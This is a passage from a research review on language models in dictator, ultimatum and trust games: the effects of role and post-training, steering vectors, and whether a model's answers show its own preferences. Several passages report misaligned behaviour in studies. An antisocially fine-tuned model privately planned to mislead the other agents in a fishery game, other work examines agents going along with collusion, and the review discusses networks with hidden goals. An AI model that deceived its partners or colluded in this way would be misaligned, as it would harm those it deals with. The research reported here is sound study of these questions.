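| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | −13 points | 30% → 10% | 50% → 48% |
| GPT-5 mini | −10 points | 7% → 1% | 18% → 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −5 points | 50% → 75% | 83% → 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1 point | 28% → 43% | 20% → 3% |
| Mistral 7B | +1 point | 52% → 62% | 67% → 63% |

Gemma's overall effect of −1 point is the average of two large changes in opposite directions. As an advisor, it proposed 15 points more to an AI and 17 points less to a human. The increase for AI responders also depends on the stakes. According to the regression, Gemma's advised offer rose from almost nothing at $10 to well over half at $10,000, while its offers on its own behalf fell from half to about 5%. Mistral's effects are smaller but also cancel out, so the overall effect understates the role's influence on both models.

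Araujo and Uhlig read the models' written rationales and concluded that the generous offers were not errors. An offer as strange as 97% could have come from a model confusing the two fields it had to fill in, "keep" and "distribute", but many rationales recommended giving up more to avoid a refusal. Yet when Llama 3.3 played the responder against another AI, the lowest share it would accept averaged 28%, so by its own standard it had no need to offer nearly everything.

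The role also affects the minimum offer a model sets as responder, but mainly when the proposer is an AI. Playing for itself against another AI, Llama 3.2 would accept about 8%, but it told a human in the same position to insist on 50%. Llama 3.3 went the other way, setting a minimum of 28% for itself and 3% for the human. With a human proposer, each of these models set the same or nearly the same minimum in both roles. One possible reason is that the prompt for playing on its own behalf identifies the model as an AI only when it calls the other player "another" AI. When the proposer is just "someone", the model may be answering as a human would.

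Discarded answers make some of these comparisons less secure. Araujo and Uhlig kept only complete answers whose amounts added up, and they do not report how many they dropped. They kept 779 for GPT-5 mini, while 50 runs for each of the 16 combinations would have given 800. The missing answers, about 21, all come from the advisor role and are too few to explain the model's results. Gemma has 1,600 usable answers and Llama 3.2 only 1,200, so if both models ran equally often, a quarter of Llama 3.2's are missing. Llama 3.2's advice about AI responders seems to cover only $10 and $100. At those two stakes, it offered 62% on its own behalf and 75% as an advisor, a smaller gap than the 25 points in the table. Llama 3.3's missing answers appear to come only from the combination in which it divides $10,000 with another AI on its own behalf.

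The prompts differ in more than the role. Only the advisor prompt mentions an economic problem, which may lead the model to textbook solutions, and it asks what the user *should* propose. It also gives the model a user to help, and an assistant that favours its user would advise a lower offer because the user keeps the rest. This could explain Llama 3.3's drop. In Cook and colleagues' game, the same tendency would have raised offers under direct address, where the user is the recipient, but most of the models in that study did not behave this way.

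Smaller offers can leave the user worse off. GPT-5 mini advised offering a human responder about 4%, which matches the textbook prediction but which many people would refuse. If a human refuses anything below 25%, as Araujo and Uhlig assumed, a user who followed this advice would lose about 92% of the best possible payoff, compared with about 60% when the model played for itself.

### What people expect from an AI that decides for someone

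A model can also have a role between these two, in which it makes the decision but the money belongs to a person. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) examines what people consider appropriate in that case. Its findings show whether people think the role should make a difference, not whether it changes models' choices.

In the first experiment, 1,153 people from a representative British sample rated all eleven ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds. Half rated the divisions as choices made by a human dictator, and the others rated them as choices made by a language model to which a human had delegated the decision. Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one in their group, which gave them a reason to report the shared norm instead of a personal opinion.

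The equal split had the highest average rating in both groups. But people rated eight of the eleven splits as less appropriate when the model made them, including every split that favoured the dictator. The difference was largest for gifts of £4 and £5. For the equal split it was 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to about three in ten people lowering their rating by one step. Since people rated even the equal split lower, part of the effect is probably a dislike of leaving such decisions to a machine. There was no clear difference for gifts of £8 or more, though nearly twice as many people gave the top rating to a gift of the whole £10 when the model made it.

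In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it is to refuse an offer in the ultimatum game. They found it no more acceptable to refuse a low offer from a model than from a human, but more acceptable to refuse an offer of more than half the money if a model had made it on someone's behalf. Niszczota and Antoniou interpret this as a norm against being too generous with another person's money. Overall ratings were about the same whether a model refused on a human's behalf or a human refused.

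By these standards, a model that acts for someone should offer about half, just as a person should. People's standards therefore vary much less with the role than the offers of Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout do. Offering 97% of a user's money would be too generous, and offering 3% would be too mean. The comparison is loose because the participants judged a model that decides, not one that advises, and because Llama 3.3 offered 97% of money that the prompt described as the model's own.

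### The comparison that is still missing

A search found no study that compares "answer as a typical human" with "answer as yourself, an AI" in the same game, although one may exist. Several studies test only one of these roles, or test both in a way that does not allow a clean comparison.

*LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025), a study of simulated small-scale societies, has a prompt template with both roles. With a profile, the model must answer as a representative member of a tribe. Without one, the prompt describes the model as "an assistant that has been selected to participate in an economic experiment". This comes very close to changing only the role, but the human role is a member of a particular society, and the recipient changes from a fellow tribe member to another player. The game is also unusual because the model accepts or rejects a division that an experimenter proposes.

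Wang and colleagues gave models the same tasks without a persona and with human personas, such as "a male decision maker" or a mathematician. Occupations significantly changed what the models chose in the games, but personas did not change how consistent their choices were in a separate set of budget tasks, which tested whether a single stable preference could explain all of a player's decisions. However, the condition without a persona does not tell the model to answer as an AI.

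*BehaviorBench* (2026), a collection of tests for models in behavioural science, separates simulating a human subject from deciding on one's own behalf. It uses different tasks for each, so a difference between the scores could come from the tasks rather than the role. Einwiller and colleagues, Polachek and colleagues, and Ma each varied the instructions within one game, but Einwiller and colleagues had no human role, and the other two studies had no condition in which the model answered as an AI.

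The available experiments partly make up for the missing one. Araujo and Uhlig show how a model's choices as an AI differ from its choices as an advisor. Cook and colleagues show that a persona can change the choices of a model that otherwise never gives anything, and that in six other models it hardly matters *which* persona the prompt describes. Those six models might still choose differently as AIs, because every persona might change their choices by the same amount.

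Taking the human role from one study and the AI role from another can't fill this gap either. Gemma 3 27B appears in both main studies. It offered nothing in all three roles of Cook and colleagues' game, but when it played for itself in Araujo and Uhlig's, it offered an average of 28% to another AI and 20% to a human. The games differ in rules, stakes and wording, and the resulting difference in offers is as large as many of the role effects in either study.

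## Why do the roles give different answers, and why does the assistant show through?

Changing the role moved the offers of Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout by more than 40 percentage points. Yet a model playing a human often still gives close to half the money, much as assistants do, even in games where people give far less.

Researchers have suggested several causes. Post-training may make models favour answers that sound fair. Models may overestimate how generous people are. A role may activate different features inside the network. Or the assistant's habits may persist whatever role the prompt assigns. These can all be true at once, and one can cause another. For example, post-training could be the reason a model overestimates generosity. The evidence is strongest where changing the suspected cause also changed the choices, and weaker where researchers only saw the two occur together.

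### Does post-training favour fair answers?

During post-training, people judge a model's answers, and they can easily approve of an even split. If their approval pushes the model toward even splits, a post-trained model should give closer to half than its base model does and resemble people less in every role.

Post-trained models resemble people less. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of hundreds of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to what people did. In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the base model gave people's behaviour a higher probability than its post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, with an effect size (Cohen's *d*, measured in standard deviations) of 0.11 for instruction-tuned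 models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Among instruction-tuned Qwen models, however, it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

Post-trained models were also less accurate at naming the most common human answer, so their more uniform answers cannot fully explain why they predict people less well. A model that only gave the most common answer too often would still name it correctly. A preference for fairness cannot fully explain the loss either, because the loss was largest in tasks about language and reasoning. Further training does not always make a model less human-like. Centaur, which researchers trained further on human choices, predicted people better than the model it was built from, even on new tasks (*d* = 0.28).

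Results from games are less one-sided. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* compares 120 base models with their post-trained versions. In bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games, the base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In one-shot matrix games, the post-trained model was the better predictor about four times as often as the base model, and post-trained models also predicted better in the first round of the longer games. The paper attributes this pattern to post-training, which pulls predictions towards normative solutions. These describe people fairly well until the players have a history to react to.

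Post-training might also help in the dictator game, since it is one-shot too. But "normative" play in this game can mean either giving nothing, which is the game-theoretic solution, or giving half, which is the socially approved choice. In the one-shot matrix games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the game-theoretic solution. The paper includes no dictator game, so it can't show whether post-training would shift predictions more toward giving nothing or giving half.

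Post-training can even make models less cooperative when they make their own choices. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three stages of seven families of small open models: the base model, the model after training on example dialogues, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same model played each other for 200 rounds. When they could see the last forty rounds, the post-trained versions cooperated less on average than the base models in all six games with two options. In the game closest to giving, a player could give up some of its own payoff to benefit two others. Base models did so in 54% of cases, models trained on example dialogues in 14%, and those with further training in 10%.

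The base models' rate stayed at 53–54% whether a donation was worth 2.4 times its cost to the others or only 1.1 times. Since the rate barely changed with the payoffs, the answers may be little better than coin tosses and are weak evidence of kindness. The prompts also told the models to aim for a high long-run payoff, so the results don't show what the models would do without a stated goal. Still, the fall from 54% to 10% is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training simply makes models generous.

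Seeing forty past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after training on example dialogues and 11 points after the final stage, in which developers reward preferred answers. Most of the growth in this effect therefore came before the final stage.

A smaller result in *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a study of moral choices, supports the same conclusion. Preference training moved OLMo-3 about one percentage point towards the option that benefits the player, even with nothing at stake. The study also found that the base model gave more probability to the option that breaks a moral rule when the prompt made it the actor than when the prompt asked for a judgement, by about 4 points under pressure and 2 points without. The base model's prompt format makes a direct comparison with the post-trained version unreliable, but some of the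 difference between advising and playing may come from the original training text.

None of these studies separately reports how much base and post-trained models give in a dictator game. Post-training might well lead models to split evenly when they only have a sum to divide, but to act in their own interest when they have payoffs to compare. DeepSeek-V3 would fit this pattern, since it shared almost equally as a dictator but rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

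### Is the model's picture of people too generous?

A model could play a human perfectly and still give too much if it overestimates how much people give. Suppose a model would give 30% as an assistant and estimates that people give 42%. Telling it to answer as a human would then raise its gift toward 42%, and the more closely it followed the instruction, the further it would end up from Engel's mean of 28%.

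Older models did overestimate how much people give. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, gave three chatbots the instructions of 108 dictator game experiments from 12 countries and asked how 1,000 people would choose in each. Bard and Bing Chat often misunderstood the task. GPT-4 predicted an average gift of 42.4% in the standard games, while the real participants gave 30.6%. It also overestimated giving in experiments that were online before 2021, the year its training text ended.

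The gap was larger in a version where dictators had to give everything or nothing. When the instructions described giving as "boosting" the other player, GPT-4 predicted that 36.8% would give, but only 5% did. It correctly predicted that more people would be generous when the selfish choice was called stealing, but it predicted 55% and the actual share was 29%.

GPT-4 is now obsolete, and these figures may not hold for current models. In 2025, the same three researchers released a public benchmark for this kind of prediction, which can be used to check newer models for the same error.

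The pattern of GPT-4's errors fits poorly with how models play human roles. In the 41 experiments with complete data, GPT-4 predicted that 21.6% of people would give everything, but only 8.5% did. That difference adds about 13 points to the predicted average gift, which is roughly the whole overestimate. GPT-4 also predicted too few even splits, 15.7% instead of 25.9%. Models playing humans typically make the opposite mistake, often giving half and rarely everything. If they relied on predictions like GPT-4's, they would give everything about one time in five.

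A model can represent people accurately on average and still simulate them inaccurately in a particular game. The models that Polachek and colleagues tested may have defaulted to the usual ultimatum game offer, which was too high given that experiment's unusual instructions.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, directly changed a model's picture of people. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented news articles, research papers, forum threads and other documents about how people use AI assistants. The documents came in four matched sets, each with more than 12,000 training texts. The sets covered the same tasks but gave users different motives: to help others, to exploit others, to pursue legitimate goals of their own, or simply to finish the task. The documents described users' intentions and contained no instructions for the model itself to be generous or selfish.

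The copies then played the investor in a trust game with $10. When they knew nothing about the other player's past, the "prosocial" copies, which had learned that users help others, predicted larger returns than the "antisocial" copies did and sent more money. After ten exchanges in which the other player had returned little, the antisocial copies sent $0.08 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record, so risk alone doesn't explain why they sent the person so little. The prosocial copies sent $4.30 to the person and $5.40 to the device.

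This is good evidence that a model's view of people can change what it does with money, but the training also changed the model's own character. The antisocial copies scored higher on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. In a simulated fishery, one antisocial copy among four unmodified models led all 15 groups to exhaust the fish stock, and in every run it privately planned to mislead the others. Kumar and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. For example, training on documents about misbehaving AI systems did not have the same effects.

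Their repetition with OLMo-3.1-32B raises another doubt. The prosocial copy sent $3.40 to a stranger, the original model $2.30 and the antisocial copy $1.10, as the theory predicts. But the antisocial copy's expected return from a full transfer was slightly higher than the prosocial copy's, $13.20 against $12.60, so lower expected returns cannot explain why it sent less.

In a dictator game, a player cannot expect a return. When Kumar and colleagues removed the possibility of a return, the prosocial copies of Qwen still gave more to AI users on average, but the antisocial copies varied considerably between training runs. The researchers varied who the other player was, not whether the model played as a human or an AI. So nobody has yet shown that a model with a more negative view of people gives less when it plays as a human.

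### How could a role change the choice inside the network?

As a model processes a prompt, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called the layer's activity. The role can affect the model's choice only through this activity. Zhang and colleagues traced such a path from role to choice in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although they compared a "generous" player with a "selfish" one, not a human with an assistant.

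Their main tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity *h* down into simpler parts:

*h* ≈ Σ *a<sub>i</sub>* *d<sub>i</sub>*

Each *d<sub>i</sub>* is a fixed pattern called a feature, and *a<sub>i</sub>* is its strength at that moment. Nearly all the strengths are zero, so researchers can examine the few active features and often recognise what they have in common.

Zhang and colleagues began with pairs of dictator game prompts that differed in a single word, such as "generous" or "selfish". They compared feature activity under the two prompts and kept the 2,048 features that differed most reliably, about one in every 4,000. To find out what these features do, they looked at which words each one makes more likely. Of the strategy-related features, two-thirds promoted words such as "zero" and "minimal", and the rest promoted words such as "split" and "equal".

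They also sorted the 2,048 features by the kind of task that activates them. Of these, 328 were relatively more active in tasks that need several steps of reasoning, and 327 in quick judgements based on association or emotion.

A difference in activity might still be a side effect, so the researchers tested the features by activation patching. They ran the generous prompt but replaced only the strengths of selected features with their values from the selfish prompt. Patching the reasoning features lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. Patching the quick-judgement features lowered it by only 1.0 point, and patching an equally large random set of the remaining features lowered it by 0.6 points. The reverse swap raised gifts under the selfish prompt. The large effect of the reasoning features fits the finding that models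 give different amounts when they reason.

In the last step, the researchers combined the features into one direction *f* and added it to the activity under a neutral prompt:

*h*′ = *h* + *αf*

Positive values of *α* moved gifts towards half, and negative values moved them towards zero. The direction also worked in games that the researchers hadn't used to find it. In the trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with *α* = 1 and 2.8% with *α* = −1. Its answers to three number puzzles barely changed, so the direction does not simply make numbers larger or smaller.

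Without steering, this model gave away almost half in the dictator game but sent far less in the trust game, even though some of that money might come back. A fixed level of altruism can't explain both choices. The steering direction evidently makes the model more or less generous relative to a starting point that differs between games.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found a similar direction using moral dilemmas instead of economic games. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer 50 dilemmas, about topics like volunteering and helping coworkers, both altruistically and non-altruistically, and took the average difference in the model's activity between the two kinds of answers. Adding this difference while the model played a dictator game raised its average gift from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. Subtracting it had a weak effect, and strong subtraction even raised some gifts,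 so selfishness may not simply be the opposite of altruism inside the network.

They also built a direction for expecting altruism from others. It had a larger effect on the model's forecasts of what another player would give than the direction for the model's own altruism did. The two directions only partly overlap. A model could therefore overestimate people's generosity without being especially generous itself, and a prompt could affect its expectations of others more than its own generosity, or the reverse.

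These results show that internal directions can change gifts, but not that a human-subject prompt works through them. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), a study of whether an AI agent goes along with collusion, shows how such an inference can fail. Between 16 and 64 features per layer distinguished prompts that addressed the agent as "you" from prompts that did not, but most of the features that separated agents that went along from those that did not were outside this set. Steering along the direction for the "you" framing did not change the decision, while steering along another direction did. The paper attributes the effect of the framing to what builds up over the conversation.

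The same could be true of roles. Researchers could probably find features that distinguish "you are a human participant" from "you are an AI system" easily, since the texts are different. But they would have to swap those features to test whether the features affect the gift.

### Do the assistant's habits persist under the role?

If the assistant's habits persist, they should be easiest to see when a prompt assigns an uncooperative role. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) tested this with six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The models played 2,700 ultimatum games over $10, with each player prompted to be greedy, fair or selfless. A refusal led to a new offer, and both players got nothing if they had not agreed after five rounds.

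The models' stated intentions matched their roles, but their play was more moderate. According to the revised version of October 2026, greedy proposers labelled their opening strategy as greedy in 896 of 899 games, but they ended up with only 60–64% of the money on average. The researchers expected a greedy proposer to claim at least 70%. Selfless players also moved towards the middle. When selfless responders accepted an offer they had labelled unfavourable, they still received $4.37 on average, although the prompt did not make clear for whom the offer should be unfavourable.

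Models in the greedy role thus chose strategies that fit the role, but the amounts they took fell short of it. It is unclear whether the assistant's habits explain the shortfall. The 70% standard is the researchers' own rule of thumb and applies to opening offers, whereas proposers kept 60–64% after bargaining. Their opening offers also missed the standard, but a greedy player has good reason to compromise when a refusal could leave it with nothing.

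Yadav and colleagues hypothesize that cooperative fine-tuning keeps models from being fully selfish or selfless. They tested no base models and did not examine the models' internal activity, and they acknowledge that the pattern could also come from the original training text.

Models can follow selfish roles very closely when the other player can't reject the offer. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023), an early study of GPT models, players with selfish or competitive roles consistently gave nothing in the dictator game. The newer models that Horton and colleagues tested followed such roles nearly as closely, though Llama-3.1-8B still gave over a fifth of the money when Zhang and colleagues gave it a selfish role. An explicit motive can therefore override the assistant's habits in some models. The instruction to be "human" names no motive, so those habits have more influence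 on the choice.

Prompts do not seem to undo what post-training changed. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, base models still predicted choices in bargaining and negotiation better than post-trained models in 105 of 108 comparisons when the prompt asked what a human would do, and in 100 of 106 when it described a selfish player. This is the most direct sign that some effect of post-training persists when the prompt assigns a human role, at least when a model predicts choices in longer games.

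Weak persona effects, such as those Cook and colleagues found, are less convincing evidence that the assistant shows through. Binz and colleagues gave models real participants' age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire answers. This barely changed how well the models predicted individuals, and it helped base models no more than post-trained ones. If the assistant were blocking the persona, base models should have benefited more. Moon and colleagues got human-like group differences from base models, but they used long life stories and did not try to predict individuals.

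The best evidence that the assistant persists beneath the role comes from outside economic games. Developers test AI assistants by having language models play customers, and these simulated users tend to be too patient and helpful. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on the same conversations once as the user and once as the assistant. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity over many conversations to get a "user" direction. This direction pointed away from most of the 20 assistant traits they measured, and most strongly from being accommodating, rational and cooperative.

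Adding the direction made the model write more like a real user. Its requests scored 3.8 instead of 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, and steering the opposite way lowered the score to 1.1. Steering at the most effective layers also worked better than a prompt that asked for user-like messages. The model also abandoned the conversation more often, in 67% of cases instead of 48%, but almost never at the point where the real user had. Steering made the model less like an assistant, but Jeong and colleagues also found that it exaggerated user behaviour and could override the profile of the particular user.

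Steering towards the user might also reduce giving in a dictator game, since cooperativeness lies on the assistant's side of this direction, but Kumar and colleagues' results give reason for doubt. Training on their documents moved Qwen3-32B along the "Assistant Axis", a direction that separates the assistant's character from others, and the antisocial copies moved furthest. When they limited this movement, the amounts the copies sent in the trust game hardly changed. How much a model trusts people with money may therefore depend little on how assistant-like it is.

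### Which causes have researchers tested by intervention?

The evidence is strongest for internal features, because when Zhang and colleagues and Sun and Zhang changed the activity of these features, the gifts changed too. This shows that features for generosity affect giving, but it is still a guess that a human or assistant role acts through them.

Intervention experiments also support the idea that a model's picture of people affects how it plays, but they cover only trust games, and the interventions changed the model's own character too. Only correlational evidence supports the explanation that models give too much when prompted as human subjects because they overestimate how generous people are.

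Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is also a kind of intervention, since the developers changed only the model. The comparison provides convincing evidence that post-training makes models worse at predicting people overall. But post-training changes many things at once, and it lowers cooperation in repeated games, so a specific preference for fair-sounding answers remains unproven.

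The evidence that the assistant persists includes an intervention with simulated users, but in economic games it is only correlational. One experiment could address this gap and the question about features. Researchers could measure the difference in a model's internal activity between two prompts that are identical except that one says "you are a human participant" and the other says "you are an AI system", then swap that difference during a dictator game. If the gift followed the activity instead of the words, the role would be acting through that difference. If a model in the human role gave less once the assistant's share of the activity was removed, that would be direct evidence that the assistant shows through.

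## Which answer, if either, is the model's own preference?

Even if researchers knew exactly how a role changes the amount a model gives, they would still have to decide whether that amount shows what the model prefers. That depends on what counts as a preference, and there are four main positions. The first is that the assistant's answer is the model's own preference. The second is that no answer is, because the assistant is as much a role as the human participant. The third counts only what stays the same when the role and the wording change. Fourth, some economists use "preference" to summarize choices, without meaning that the model wants anything.

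Whichever position is right, neither the human-subject prompt nor the advisor prompt asks what the model would choose for itself.

### Simulating a person is a statement about people

A model that gives $30 as a human participant is estimating what such a person would give, provided it follows the instruction. The answer doesn't show what the model itself prefers, just as a 70% forecast of rain doesn't show that the forecaster hopes for rain. Unlike a preference, an estimate can be wrong about people, so the match with human data measures how much the model knows about people and how well it turns that knowledge into answers. A generous model and a selfish one that knew the same amount about people would give identical answers if they simulated perfectly.

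The assistant's preferences can affect what a model writes even when it is simulating someone else. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, describes a test in which a text in the user's voice says a coin flip will decide between two tasks. Heads means calculating the odds of a dice roll, one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's favourite tasks according to Anthropic's earlier tests. Tails means writing a program to help poison a city's water supply, one of its least favourite. The text breaks off just before the result, while the user is still speaking, so the model only has to predict how the coin landed. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The bias towards the preferred task appeared across 50 versions that varied the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin. The base model usually put the chance near 50%.

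Sonnet 4.5's prediction of someone else's words thus leaned towards what the assistant would have liked. A human-subject prompt may suffer from the same bias, which would fit the signs that the assistant's habits persist under a role. A researcher could estimate its size by asking one model three things: how much people give on average (*b*), how much it gives as itself (*a*), and how much it gives as a human participant (*h*). The simplest assumption is that the simulated gift mixes the other two,

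*h* = (1 − *w*) × *b* + *w* × *a*

where *w* is the weight of the assistant's habits. If a model says that people give 30%, gives 50% as itself and gives 45% as a human, *w* is 0.75, and only a quarter of the weight is on its belief about people. The method fails when *a* and *b* are equal, and it would mislead if something else moved the simulated gift, such as an inability to vary answers.

A model may also estimate what people would do when nobody has asked it to. When Cook and colleagues asked Phi 4 why it hadn't made the most profitable offer, it replied that its offer was closer to human behaviour. A model's explanation after the fact may not describe what produced the offer, but if this one does, Phi 4 was partly estimating what people do.

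### Advice is about someone else's interests

An assistant that shares its own money equally but tells another player to keep everything may be consistent. Similarly, a lawyer who gives half her income to charity doesn't contradict herself by advising a client to claim every tax deduction, since that advice is part of doing her job well.

In the formula that Cook and colleagues fitted to the models' offers, a player who strongly dislikes keeping the larger share does best by offering half, and one who cares only about money does best by offering nothing. An assistant that dislikes keeping the larger share can therefore offer half when it plays for itself and still correctly advise a client who cares only about money to offer nothing, because its advice depends on the client's values and its own willingness to help.

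When a prompt uses the word "should", it is often unclear which values the answer is meant to reflect. One version of the dictator game in the same study ends with the question "What should Player A choose for *p*?", which could mean the most profitable share, the fairest one, or the one a decent person would choose in Player A's place. Two models with the same values might answer 0 and 0.5 because they read the question differently. A model's advice conflicts with its own choice only if it presents the advice as a moral rule for everyone, including itself, and then breaks the rule.

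An assistant's advice shows how far it will put a client's interests above a stranger's. OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3 advised Player A to offer about half, so unless they misread the rules, they put their own standard of fairness ahead of Player A's goal. That advice is better evidence about the assistant than a recommendation to offer nothing, which any obedient model would give.

### The case for the assistant's answer

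When a model answers a user, negotiates with a supplier or approves a refund, it does so as the assistant, not as a simulated participant in an economics experiment. If one of the two answers has to count as the model's own preference, the assistant's is the obvious candidate.

Marks and colleagues give this idea a theoretical basis. They distinguish the network from the Assistant, a character whose words the network produces, much as a novelist writes a character's dialogue. They think it is risky to ascribe goals or values to the network but sensible to ascribe them to the character, as readers do with people in stories to predict what happens next. A preference in this sense helps explain choices other than the one that revealed it. For example, if the Claude character prefers not to answer harmful requests, one can predict that it would also prefer not to be retrained to answer them.

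Generosity seems to be part of some models' default character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' internal activity when they answered 240 questions in their default manner with their activity when a prompt told them to show one of 240 traits, such as calm or sarcasm. "Generous" was among the five traits closest to the default in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, but not in Gemma 2 27B, whose default was closer to "calm" and "methodical". Llama 3.3 is also the model that offered other players most of its money in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games. The connection is loose, because sounding generous in conversation is different from giving away money.

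The obvious objection is that an assistant has no use for money. A person who gives away something worthless to them hasn't shown much generosity. Suppose the assistant values each dollar it keeps at *c* and each dollar the other player gets at *g*. Giving away a share *p* of $100 is then worth

100 × [*c* × (1 − *p*) + *g* × *p*]

If *c* is zero, any goodwill towards the other player, however slight, makes it best to give everything, so the size of the gift doesn't measure how strong the goodwill is.

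But this objection doesn't explain the amount models give. An assistant with no use for money and some goodwill should give 100%, and one with no use for money and no goodwill has no reason to give any particular amount. Models that answer directly usually give about half, which looks more like following a rule about how to divide things than making a sacrifice. Such a rule can be a real preference even if the model gives up nothing by following it, just as a judge gives up nothing by dividing an estate equally between two heirs.

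The assistant may also treat money as if it mattered. Marks and colleagues point out that assistants sometimes describe themselves as human. For example, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. A character built largely from human examples might keep $50 simply because people do.

Researchers could avoid this problem by having the assistant divide something it does seem to care about. Anthropic has ranked the tasks that Sonnet 4.5 likes and dislikes, so researchers could ask it to divide five pleasant tasks and five tedious ones between itself and another AI. If it still divided them equally, it would be giving up tasks it prefers. In practice, an assistant's generosity may also cost someone else, as when it gives away money it handles for a user.

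### The case that both answers are roles

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) makes the best-known argument against giving the assistant a special status. A base model continues as whichever character the prompt describes, whether that is a friendly, helpful AI or a car dealer. Shanahan and colleagues call the program that does this a simulator. They argue that it has no beliefs, preferences or goals, "not even simulated versions", and that there is no true voice underneath the characters.

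They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, whereas a language model gives answers that fit its earlier ones without having picked an object. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object.

Suppose a model playing the dictator game as a human participant gives away $30, and the researcher then asks its age and occupation. If the reply is generated twice from that same point, one run might describe a student who is behind on the rent and the other a retired nurse. Neither character chose to give $30, because neither existed when the model gave the money. This is a strong reason to deny that the answer a model gives as a human participant is anyone's preference.

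The argument is weaker for the assistant. Shanahan and colleagues limited their claims to base models and wrote that the effect of further training on the role-play picture was unclear. They suggested that the line between the simulator and its characters might begin to break down, and more recent work supports this. Lu and colleagues had their three models answer the same questions in 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and looked for the main ways in which the models' internal activity differed between roles. On the most important of these dimensions, the default assistant was only 3% of the full range from one end, while on the next nine it was in the middle. The largest difference between roles is therefore roughly how much they resemble the assistant, so the assistant isn't just another role.

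The models also tended to keep this identity when a prompt gave them another role. When told to be a lawyer or a researcher, they typically offered legal advice or research help while still describing themselves as AI systems. They took on the role more fully when Lu and colleagues shifted their internal activity away from the assistant. A model told to be a "human participant" might likewise answer as an AI helping with an experiment, though nobody has checked this in an economic game.

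Still, the same work partly supports the role-play view. The main dimension also exists in base models, where it promotes helpful human types such as consultants and coaches, so training seems to have built the assistant out of characters that were already there. Lu and colleagues also conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant. The models drifted away from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and when users pressed them to reflect on their own workings. Asking a model at length what it really wants is therefore an unreliable way to find its own preference, because the questions may change which character answers. A plain dictator game is safer, since short, well-defined tasks kept the models in their default character.

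Marks and colleagues leave open how far the network has goals apart from those of the character it plays. On what they call the operating system view, the network is neutral, and any goals in its text belong to the characters. On the opposite view, named after the shoggoth, a monster in horror fiction, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the assistant only as long as that serves them. On this view, a gift of $50 would show how the assistant character behaves but reveal little about the network's own goals.

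There is some evidence against both extremes, a hidden agenda and a neutral engine. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats outside a chat, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, as a base model might, and showed no sign of a hidden agenda. However, a model favoured one side of a coin, which a neutral engine should not do. Marks and colleagues think the assistant's traits may influence everything the network writes, but they don't regard the question as settled.

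Philosophers also disagree about whether the characters have minds. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) describes an illusionist view, on which a character exists only in the user's imagination. Keeling and Street attribute one reason for this view to Jonathan Birch: several models may take turns producing a single character's words. They argue that the opposite view is plausible. If the illusionist view is right, the assistant's gift is nobody's preference, even if it is reliably half.

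A defender of the assistant can reply that calling something a role doesn't make it less real. People learn their manners and much of their sense of fairness from others, and we still consider these their own. Shanahan and colleagues themselves stress that a role-played action has real effects once the system can use email or a bank account. If a role is present by default in every conversation and its choices move real money, it is hard to see what else would be needed for its preferences to count as the model's own.

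### The case for what survives rewording

On the third position, a model's answer counts as a preference only if it stays the same when irrelevant details of the prompt change, such as the order of the options. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, for example, prefers it whichever one the waiter mentions first.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows how easily the format of a question can change a model's answer. The study gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. It varied whether the options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes should make no difference, but they often moved the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which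 is the standard deviation between countries. A researcher who used only one layout could have concluded that a model's values resembled Germany's, for example, when another layout would have made them resemble Brazil's.

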